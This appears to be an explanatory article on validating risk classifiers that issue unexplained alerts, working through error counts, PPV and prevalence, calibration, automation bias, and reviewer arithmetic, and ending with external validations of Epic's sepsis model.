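# Validating AI classifiers that flag risks without explaining their alerts

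## What an unexplained alert is and how its errors are counted

A risk classifier is a computer program that uses what an organisation knows about a case to estimate how likely the case is to turn out badly. The case may be a patient, a pupil, a call to a child-protection hotline or a conversation with a chatbot. Hospitals, police forces, schools and AI developers use these programs to pick out the cases a person should look at, usually from far more than anyone could review. Often that person receives only an unexplained alert, which is a warning that the case is risky, with no reasons given.

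Validating such a classifier means checking whether it accurately flags risky cases and leaves harmless ones alone, whether people act on its alerts, and, where a person reviews each alert before anything happens, whether that review removes the classifier's errors. Good results on one of these checks don't guarantee good results on the others. For example, nurses may dismiss an accurate classifier's alerts, or a school may consistently act on alerts from an inaccurate one. It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether review removes errors, because a careful reviewer and one who agrees with every alert produce the same records until an alert is wrong.

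### From the record to the action

The child-welfare department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a classifier whose path from data to decision is unusually well documented. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes what happens when someone, such as a teacher or a relative, phones a hotline. Call screeners record what the caller reports, retrieve what the department's database holds about the case, and assess the risk to the child. They then either screen the call out, which ends the matter, or screen it in, which can send a caseworker to investigate.

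According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the classifier calculates two scores at the assessment for every child on the referral, one for the risk of another referral and one for the risk of placement outside the home. The call worker sees the highest score. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool adds the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still screen the call out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

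Most systems of this kind follow the same steps. The model produces a score from input data, and the system compares it with an alert threshold, the score above which it raises an alert (in Allegheny, a score of exactly 18 also counts). A reviewer sees the alert and decides, and somebody acts or does not. An override is a recorded decision by the reviewer against the alert. Adoption is the extent to which people take the action that the alert is meant to prompt, measured from records of what they did. A referral without an alert label is not always one that the model rated as safe. During the period that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers, the tool showed a score for 92.5% of referrals and left the rest blank for lack of information.

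Choosing the threshold is a judgement about harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to operate extensively when the probability reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one on a patient who has cancer. In discussions about the model, clinicians from different countries arrived at thresholds from 5% (nineteen needless operations for each useful one) to 40% (three for every two). Two hospitals could therefore run the same model and see quite different alerts without either making a mistake.

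### Why the reasons are missing

A classifier is opaque if its user cannot inspect the basis for a given output. The cause may be secrecy, complexity or the design of the screen, and each cause has a different remedy.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as either a proprietary function that a company keeps secret or a function too complicated for any human to comprehend. Deep learning models, which pass their input through many layers of calculation, tend to be the second kind. A model can be one kind without being the other. Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, sells a proprietary model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* notes that its first version is a penalised logistic regression, in essence a weighted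 sum of facts about the patient, which a statistician could understand from its formula. A large neural network with published weights is not secret, but it is too complicated for anyone to understand.

Even a simple and public model can give its users a score without an explanation. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, reproduces the display that workers in one county saw. The example shows a risk category of 17 for the referral, separate scores for the three children (16, 15 and 17), and a plot of how often children at each score enter foster care within two years. The plot gives the worker some idea of what a 17 has meant in the past, but it does not show why the third child scored 17.

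*How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* classifies the sources of opacity slightly differently. It also includes secrecy and the complexity of machine learning, but instead of the screen it lists technical illiteracy, most people's inability to read code. The two have much the same effect on a call worker in the middle of a shift, but they need different remedies. A programming course does nothing for a worker whose screen shows only a number, but a new screen can help even if the worker never learns to program.

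Counting a classifier's errors requires only its outputs and the truth about each case, not identifying or removing any of these obstacles. The cause of the opacity matters more when somebody proposes to add explanations. A vendor can end secrecy by publishing the model, and a designer can add reasons to a screen if the model has reasons that people can understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* points out that the usual "explanation" of a model too complex to read is a separate model that imitates most of the original's behaviour. The explanation may therefore be wrong about the case in which the reviewer needs it.

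### Counting right and wrong alerts

Counting errors requires a reference standard, a procedure for deciding which cases were truly risky. Evaluators can apply it to past records, or to live cases while the classifier runs in silent mode, with its output hidden from staff so that the alerts cannot change what happens to the cases. Each case is then counted as a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.

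Suppose a classifier processes 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are risky. It flags 80% of the risky cases and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Truly risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| No alert | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The usual measures are all divisions of one number in this table by another.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
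|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | risky cases ÷ all cases | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity | true alerts ÷ risky cases | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
| Specificity | harmless cases without an alert ÷ harmless cases | 94,050 ÷ 99,000 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true alerts ÷ all alerts | 800 ÷ 5,750 = 13.9% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | harmless cases without an alert ÷ all cases without an alert | 94,050 ÷ 94,250 = 99.8% |
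| Accuracy | correct outputs ÷ all cases | 94,850 ÷ 100,000 = 94.85% |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the classifier is right given the patient's true condition, which, as Van Calster and colleagues stress, nobody knows at the moment of the alert. A nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is that this patient is in danger, and only the PPV gives that probability. In the example, the PPV is about one in seven, even though the classifier is 95% specific.

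Accuracy is the least useful measure in this setting because, when risky cases are rare, a program can score very high without ever raising an alert. The classifier in the example is 94.85% accurate. A program that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate, since it would be right about the 99,000 harmless cases and wrong about only the 1,000 risky ones.

The NPV similarly makes the classifier look better than it is. Of the cases without an alert, 99.8% are harmless, but so are 99% of all cases. The other 0.2% are 200 risky cases that the classifier missed, a fifth of all the risky cases.

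Whether a PPV of 13.9% is bad depends on how much harm a false alert does. Staff handle 4,950 false alerts to reach 800 true ones, or about 6.2 for each. By the same reasoning that links ADNEX's threshold to needless operations, acting on every alert is better than acting on none if the benefit of catching a risky case is more than about 6.2 times the harm of a false alert. That condition is easily met when the action is a second look at a chart, but much less obviously met when it is a police visit or an investigation of a family.

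### What prevalence does to an alert

The same classifier can produce mostly false alerts in one place and mostly true ones in another. The formula for the PPV shows why:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If prevalence rises to 10% and the classifier stays the same, 10,000 of 100,000 cases are risky, and the classifier flags 8,000 of them. It also flags 5% of the 90,000 harmless cases, or 4,500. The PPV is therefore 8,000 ÷ 12,500, or 64%.

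| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 20 | 1.6% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 200 | 13.9% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 64.0% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 94.1% | 82.6% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes across the first three rows, but the number of true alerts does. Missed cases increase along with true alerts, so the classifier can miss the most people in a setting where its alerts look trustworthy.

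For this reason, a PPV quoted without its prevalence means very little. In the study that Van Calster and colleagues use, ADNEX at its 10% threshold flagged 578 of the 894 women, and 414 of those 578 had cancer, a PPV of 72%. The PPV was this high because 49% of the women had a malignant tumour, even though the specificity was only 64%, far below the 95% of the example. The University of Florida's *Interpreting AI Predictions with Confidence*, a teaching page for clinicians, gives invented figures for a model that predicts respiratory failure: sensitivity 68%, specificity 97%, PPV 88%. These figures are consistent only if about 24% of the patients have respiratory failure. On a ward where 1% do, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 18.6%. Low values also occur in practice. Earlier research on Epic's first sepsis model, cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive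 model*, found a PPV of 12%.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant when prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* says they can be treated as stable "for all intents and purposes", but notes that they can shift in practice. The evidence that they shift is fairly strong. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a large sample of diagnostic studies and found that higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports pooled analyses in which specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of added prevalence. If those figures are percentage points, the rise in prevalence from 1% to 10% would lower the specificity in the example from 95% to between 94.1% and 90.5%. With sensitivity still at 80%, the PPV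 would then be between 60% and 48% instead of 64%. Prevalence still has a very large effect, but the table is only a first approximation.

The mix of patients can matter even more. The ratio of sensitivity to (1 − specificity), called the positive likelihood ratio, measures how much an alert should change one's estimate of the risk. In the example it is 80 ÷ 5 = 16, so an alert turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 16 to 99, or 13.9% as before. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. At a prevalence of 1%, a positive result would mean a 14.7% chance of disease in the first group and a 3.7% chance in the second. A reviewer who sees only "positive" cannot tell which chance applies unless she knows about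 the blood pressure effect.

### Scores behind the alert: AUC and calibration

Unlike the measures so far, the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the threshold lies. It is the probability that a randomly chosen risky case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two risky cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the risky case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every risky case scores higher than every harmless one.

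Developers like to report the AUC because it summarizes a model in one number, but it measures only how well the model ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. They also reject the idea that a particular AUC shows a model is useful. A model with a high AUC can still produce many false alerts. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 across four American health systems, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a low PPV and a high alert burden.

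Calibration is the agreement between scores and outcomes. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes it as P[Y=1 | S=r] = r, which means that among cases with a score of r, a fraction r turn out to be risky. Of 200 cases with a score of 0.30, 60 should be risky. A quick check is to divide the number of risky cases observed by the sum of the scores. For the ADNEX model, that ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than predicted.

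Poor calibration changes the true risk at which an alert fires, without anyone noticing. If a model underestimates risk, a hospital that sets its alert threshold at 10% gets alerts only when the true risk is higher than that, so it misses more patients than it agreed to miss. A model can also be right on average but wrong at the extremes. *Calibration* explains that a calibration slope below 1 indicates estimates that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Someone who receives an alert without an explanation can't see these errors. She can judge how likely the alert is to be correct only from the local PPV, which someone has to calculate by counting true and false alerts.

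### When people follow the classifier, and when they relax

A false alert does no harm if the reviewer dismisses it, and someone who is looking may still find a missed case. Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated output in place of one's own checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on simulator and scenario experiments, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias can produce. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because no alert was raised. In the example of 100,000 cases, the 4,950 false alerts could lead to commission errors and the 200 missed cases could lead to omission errors.

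A reviewer can follow a false alert without showing automation bias. Skitka gave some students a monitoring aid and others none, then compared how many of six events they missed when the aid gave no alert. Students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for those without. The comparison shows the bias, since people overlook things without computers too. The students also knew that their gauges were always right and the aid was not, so those who followed the aid against the gauges were plainly mistaken. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested pathologists estimating tumour cells with and without an AI. The pathologists had first given their own answers, and in 7% of cases they gave up a correct one for the AI's wrong one. A reviewer with an unexplained alert and little evidence on file may have neither a reliable gauge nor an earlier answer of her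 own to compare it with. If she follows a false alert, she may have acted reasonably on what she had. The term over-reliance therefore fits only cases in which the evidence available to the reviewer showed that the classifier was wrong.

Research on alarms uses the word reliance more narrowly. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is holding back, or attending to something else, when there is no alert. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) sets out the theoretical argument that the two should have separate causes. How readily people act on an alert should depend on the PPV, and how much they relax without one should depend on the NPV. A perfectly rational reviewer of the example classifier would therefore doubt every alert and relax whenever there was none.

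False alarms can reduce people's trust in an aid's silence (reliance) as well as in its alarms (compliance). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while they watched a gauge for failures. One group had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. Because this aid never missed a failure, the students could have given the joystick their full attention until the alarm sounded. But they tracked worse than students with a flawless aid, even on trials when the aid stayed silent, which suggests that they were checking the gauge themselves. An aid that missed failures appeared to affect only reliance.

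Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with 60 students who searched blurred images for a target digit. Students whose warnings were right 95% of the time relaxed when no warning appeared, but those whose warnings were right 75% of the time did not relax at all, even though the "no threat" signal was equally dependable in both groups. Changing the dependability of that signal had no detectable effect on how students responded to warnings, but with about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

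The experiments give only weak evidence that a classifier with many false alerts, such as one with a PPV of 12% in a hospital, might at least keep its reviewers looking for the cases it misses. Half of all trials in both experiments contained a real problem, so a student who ignored the aid and looked for herself often found one. The lowest PPV in either experiment was about 56%. A reviewer of the 100,000 cases would have to search 94,250 without alerts to find the 200 that the classifier missed, and the students' behaviour doesn't indicate that she would keep looking.

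## What a human reviewer can add in principle

A reviewer can confirm an alert, so that somebody acts on it, or dismiss it. Her effect on the classifier's errors depends on t, the share of true alerts she confirms, and f, the share of false alerts she confirms. The false alarm rate below is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert, or 1 − specificity.

- sensitivity after review = sensitivity × t
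- false alarm rate after review = false alarm rate × f
- odds that a confirmed alert is true = odds that any alert is true × (t ÷ f)

In the example of 100,000 cases, suppose that the reviewer confirms 90% of the true alerts and 30% of the false ones.

| | Alerts alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 800 | 720 |
| False alerts acted on | 4,950 | 1,485 |
| Risky cases missed | 200 | 280 |
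| Sensitivity | 80% | 72% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98.5% |
| PPV | 13.9% | 32.7% |

The confirmed alerts are much more likely to be correct than the raw ones, but 80 additional risky cases go without help. A more skilled reviewer could at best eliminate that loss, because t cannot exceed 100%.

A reviewer who confirms every alert (t = f = 100%) changes nothing. One who confirms half the alerts at random does worse, because she leaves the PPV at 13.9% and cuts the sensitivity from 80% to 40%. Her many overrides could nevertheless make her look more careful than the first reviewer.

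An organisation can also cut false alerts without a reviewer, by raising the alert threshold. Comparing this fairly with human review requires a measure of accuracy that does not depend on how readily cases are flagged. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that signal detection theory provides such a measure for a person, a machine or the two together. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of risky and harmless cases form two bell curves of equal width. The measure, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. For the example classifier it is 2.49.

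Raising the threshold does not change d′. If the scores follow such curves, raising it enough to cut the false alarm rate to 1.5% would reduce sensitivity to about 62%. The reviewer achieves the same false alarm rate with a sensitivity of 72%, so she catches about 96 risky cases that the higher threshold would miss. But if she confirmed only 70% of the true alerts, sensitivity after review would be 56%, and the organisation would do better to raise the threshold instead and save her salary.

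### Cases without an alert

A reviewer who looks only at alerts can never find the 200 risky cases that the classifier missed. One who looks at every case can. If she also catches a share u of the missed cases, sensitivity becomes:

sensitivity × t + (1 − sensitivity) × u

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the risky cases without an alert and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. She finds 820 risky cases in all, a sensitivity of 82%, and her false alarms rise from 1,485 to about 2,426. To do this, she reads 100,000 files instead of 5,750, and only one in 471 of the files without an alert is risky.

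In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the operators of automated factories and power plants, Bainbridge (1983) doubts that people can monitor for rare problems. She cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display on which little happened for more than about half an hour. She concludes that monitoring requires an automatic alarm, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers who read files are more active than operators watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to them, but they too rarely have anything to find.

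The 200 missed cases also include only the kind of risk that the classifier was meant to detect. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether language models given a narrow task still report other dangers. Shin gave four models 64 written radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding such as a tension pneumothorax (air trapped in the chest that can stop the heart). The models almost always reported the dangerous finding when asked for all significant findings, but when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the dangerous finding in between 8% and 53% of scenarios, depending on the model.

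Shin describes the model and its human overseer as two attention gates in series, and argues that the people who most trust an accurate system are the least able to recover what it leaves out. The experiments tested only the models, on artificial cases, with other language models as judges, so the claim about overseers rests on earlier research. The remedy that worked was to ask a separate critic an open-ended question, which restored every omitted finding in a probe of 24 scenarios. A doctor who examines the original scan with an open question might do the same, but would need the scan because the first model's report omits the finding.

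### Errors that the reviewer and the classifier share

The value of f depends on both the reviewer and which false alerts the classifier sends her. Suppose that half of the 4,950 false alerts are easy to recognise and half are hard. She dismisses 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, which gives the f of 30% used above. The developer then releases a better classifier that no longer raises the easy false alerts. The same reviewer, working just as carefully, now dismisses only 45% of the false alerts she sees, so f rises to 55%.

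The better classifier raises 3,275 alerts, and its PPV before review is 24.4%, compared with 13.9% for the old classifier. After review, PPV would rise only from 32.7% to 34.6%, because most of the false alerts that the better classifier removes are ones the reviewer was already dismissing. A manager who expected the reviewer to keep dismissing 70% of false alerts would predict 49.2%.

Bainbridge noticed something similar in industry, where designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". She adds that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. The example doesn't rely on this, because it assumes the reviewer is as good at hard cases as ever. But Bainbridge argues that people keep their knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. If that holds for reviewers, even the 45% might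 decline.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, give the problem a mathematical form. They treat an alarm and its operator as a single detection system, in which each component monitors a noisy channel and the noise in the two channels is partly correlated. A simple case shows why the correlation matters. If the person and the machine are equally accurate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best possible combination of their judgements has an accuracy of:

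d′ of the pair = d′ of either alone × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))

With independent errors (ρ = 0), the pair is 41% more accurate than either member. The gain falls to 15% at a correlation of 0.5 and to zero at a correlation of 1.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who watched a system for abnormal states alongside an automated alarm. The person and the alarm received information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. As their information became more dependent, the pair became worse at telling abnormal states from normal ones, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought that the more dependent conditions were probably closer to real life. That seems right for many risk classifiers, which calculate their scores from the record that the reviewer then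 opens. A nurse can add new information by examining the patient, but she may repeat the classifier's mistake if she only rereads the chart. Researchers have also tested the prediction on face recognition.

### How much an unexplained alert should count

The example classifier's alerts have a likelihood ratio of 16, and reviewers usually have evidence of their own. Suppose a reviewer judges that the contents of a file multiply the odds of risk by 5. If the alert is independent of the file, she should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by both numbers, which gives odds of 80 to 99, or a 44.7% chance that the case is risky.

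Independence here means that among risky cases the alert is equally common whatever the file contains, and that the same is true among harmless cases. A classifier that calculates its score from the file does not meet this condition. If it uses only the file, and the reviewer has already weighed the file correctly, the alert adds nothing and the odds that the case is risky stay at 5 to 99, or 4.8%. If the alert only partly repeats what the reviewer learned from the file, the probability will normally fall between 4.8% and 44.7%, a range too wide to be much use in deciding whether to send a caseworker to a family's home.

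If alerts came with reasons, a reviewer would have fewer possible causes to consider. A nurse may know that a patient's pulse is fast because he has just walked back from the bathroom. She can discount an alert based on his pulse but should hurry if it is based on a blood test she hasn't seen, and without an explanation she can't tell which it is.

An alert based on facts the reviewer already has can still be useful, because the classifier may weigh those facts better than she does. In that case, the alert is a good reason to doubt her own reading of the file. To measure how strong that reason is, an organisation could have reviewers record a judgement before they see the alert, then count how often alerts prove true among the cases they rated as safe. This would give reviewers an average likelihood ratio to apply after their own judgement, but it would not show which alerts repeat what they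 already know.

Research on advice has a similar rule for numerical estimates. The weight of advice is the distance someone moves from her first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that a weight of 50% is generally rational if the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. They also cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way on average. In their own experiment, pathologists gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their first estimate. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, which means being unduly influenced by a number one has seen. But by the 50% rule, nearly equal weight would be about right for an independent adviser of similar accuracy, so the weight alone cannot show that the pathologists trusted the AI too much.

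Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an operator who disagrees with a computer cannot trace how far she agrees with it unless it uses methods and criteria she can follow. This may mean giving up more efficient methods. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a conceptual paper about supervising AI agents, Lumbroso (2026) proposes that to help with this, a reason must state the condition under which the decision would have been different, in a form that somebody else can test. For a sepsis alert, the reason might be that the alert would not have fired if the white cell count had been normal. The nurse could then check the count and consider whether something other than sepsis explains it. Lumbroso supports the proposal with episodes from his own projects, which he presents as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

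He asks the same of reviewers. Someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy a procedure that requires only approval or rejection. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently by race for defendants with identical risk scores. The rules did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern became visible only in aggregate. Overrides can therefore add errors, and the averages t and f can hide that these errors fall mainly on one group.

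### When to follow an alert and when to ignore it

Even a reviewer who knows the exact probability that a case is risky still has to decide whether to act. Let p be that probability, B the benefit of acting on a risky case and H the harm of acting on a harmless one. Acting is better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

A reviewer who knows only whether the classifier raised an alert should act on every alert if B is more than 6.2 times H, the ratio worked out earlier. She should act on a case without an alert only if B is more than about 470 times H. Between those two ratios, her best policy is to follow the classifier every time, even though an observer might call that rubber-stamping.

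Following every alert can be rational even for a reviewer who has good evidence against some of them. If B is 50 times H, as it might be when the action is a quick blood test for a deadly infection, the rule is to act whenever the chance of risk is above 2%. If independent evidence in the file cuts the odds to a fifth of what they were, the chance is still 3.1%, and the reviewer should order the test.

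If B is only twice H, the reviewer needs a probability above 33.3%. An alert alone gives a much lower probability, so she should ignore it unless her own independent evidence multiplies the odds by at least 3.1. When such evidence is rare, a rational reviewer dismisses most alerts, including many true ones. Her override rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether she is doing her job well.

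An organisation can use the same rule to decide when to have alerts reviewed at all. The table gives the total benefit minus the total harm of three policies for the 100,000 cases, with H set to 1 and t and f at their original values of 90% and 30%.

| Benefit of acting on a risky case (B) | Ignore every alert | Act on every alert | Act on confirmed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −3,350 | −45 |
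| 5 | 0 | −950 | 2,115 |
| 10 | 0 | 3,050 | 5,715 |
| 50 | 0 | 35,050 | 34,515 |

Review is the best policy when B is between about 2.1 and 43 times H. Above that range, it does more harm than good because the harm from dismissing 80 true alerts exceeds the benefit of dismissing 3,465 false ones. These figures leave out the reviewer's time. When B is 10 times H, review gains 2,665H over acting on every alert, or 0.46H for each of the 5,750 alerts, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of checking an alert is less than about half the harm of a false alert.

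People do not follow this rule closely. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students judge a visual signal in a simulated production task with help from a warning indicator. The students adjusted partly to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging. The independence problem does not justify this behaviour, since a warning with no validity should not change a person's judgement, whatever else they know.

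People can rely on an imperfect aid too little or too much. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* cites earlier findings that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, cite studies in which people kept depending on aids that were right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would have done better alone. No general correction, such as telling reviewers to trust the classifier less, could fix both mistakes.

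Meyer's experiment also suggested the distinction between compliance with warnings and reliance on their absence. His later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, divides the influences on both into normative, task and operator factors. The cost rule is a normative factor. In the review formulas, t and f describe how a person responds to alerts, while u depends on whether she keeps looking when there is no alert, so testing one behavior does not measure the other.

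### The alarm and the person as one system

Designers usually set an alarm's threshold where the alarm works best by itself. According to Sorkin and Woods, that setting is not the best one for the alarm and operator together. Combined performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's way of monitoring, and Sorkin and Woods found that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could improve it greatly.

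If staff in the example have time to check only 2,000 of the 5,750 alerts and pick them at random, about 278 of those they check will be true. If the organisation instead raises the threshold until the classifier produces only 2,000 alerts, about 614 will be true, assuming the scores follow the bell curves described above. The classifier's sensitivity falls from 80% to 61%, so it would look worse if tested alone, but staff reach more than twice as many people at risk.

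Wickens and Colcombe explain that alarm thresholds tend to be low because designers usually assume that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. But when dangers are rare, a low threshold can produce so many false alarms that operators start to ignore the alarm. Wickens and Colcombe read Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with an alarm does better than a person alone only when false alarms are relatively infrequent.

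Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, however, led them to defend alerts that give more false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target while an imperfect alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alert produced as many misses as false alarms, and in the other it produced four false alarms for each miss. The pilots complied less with the second alert but kept the cursor on target better, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that alerts prone to misses were more harmful. The share of alerts that were true helps reconcile the two positions. In the basic yes-or-no version of the second alert, 42 of 58 alerts were true, a PPV of 72%, because more than half of the events were real conflicts. The warning from Sorkin and Woods seems more relevant at a PPV of 13.9%.

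Bainbridge has a more basic objection to human monitoring. Engineers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't follow the computer's calculations in real time, and so can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge asks which decisions the operator should accept if human judgement was inadequate for the task to begin with, and she calls the monitoring task impossible. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

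The objection is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the classifier saw. It is weaker when she can question a caller or examine a patient, since a less accurate judge with independent evidence can still improve on a more accurate judge's decisions. In the arithmetic above, the reviewer only needs to examine the evidence and confirm true alerts sufficiently more often than false ones, even if she is worse than the classifier at the task as a whole.

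*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on how people monitor automated systems and concludes that attention is central to both complacency (too little checking of an automated system) and automation bias. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, in teams as well as individually, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it. By this account, a reviewer distracted by a ringing telephone may fail to check an alert even if she knows that most alerts are false. Her values of t and f may therefore be better in a quiet room with a single task than on a busy ward.

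## Testing a classifier against past records

What a reviewer can add depends on the alerts she receives, and a hospital that buys a classifier may have only the vendor's figures on their quality. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes researchers who complained that proprietary models had led to "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Outsiders can check these figures without seeing the formula if the hospital has kept the scores and knows what happened to the patients.

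Epic's sepsis model is a useful case because several groups have tested it independently, sometimes at the same hospital, and got very different results. It is also widely used. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

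### How to score a model from its logs

Testers have to make five choices before they can count anything:

1. **Scores.** Version 2 of Epic's model gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Testers collect these from the hospital's records and decide what to do about gaps.
2. **Reference standard.** They need a rule for deciding from the records who had sepsis and when it began.
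3. **Unit of analysis.** They can count each hospitalization once, or count every prediction separately.
4. **Time window.** They decide how soon after an alert sepsis must begin for the alert to count as correct.
5. **Threshold.** Ideally, they use the same one as the hospital.

They can then fill in the same table of true and false alerts as for any other classifier. But each choice can change the result, and studies rarely make the same ones. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of many sepsis models, reports a pooled AUC of 0.926 for the 22 studies that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead and 0.894 for the eight with shorter lead times, although one would expect sepsis to be easier to predict when it is close. The ranges overlap heavily and the studies defined their windows differently, so the comparison does not show that early prediction is easier. An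 AUC is hard to interpret without knowing the choices behind it.

### The first version in Michigan and Houston

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. They counted a patient as septic if the records met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if a diagnosis code for sepsis accompanied two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this standard, 7% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis. With the threshold at a score of 6, their counts give this table:

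| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases (33% sensitivity). Its positive predictive value was 12%, and its AUC was 0.63.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and the company disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that this trains a model to predict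 the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Under Epic's definition, a patient whose sepsis clinicians overlooked would count as healthy.

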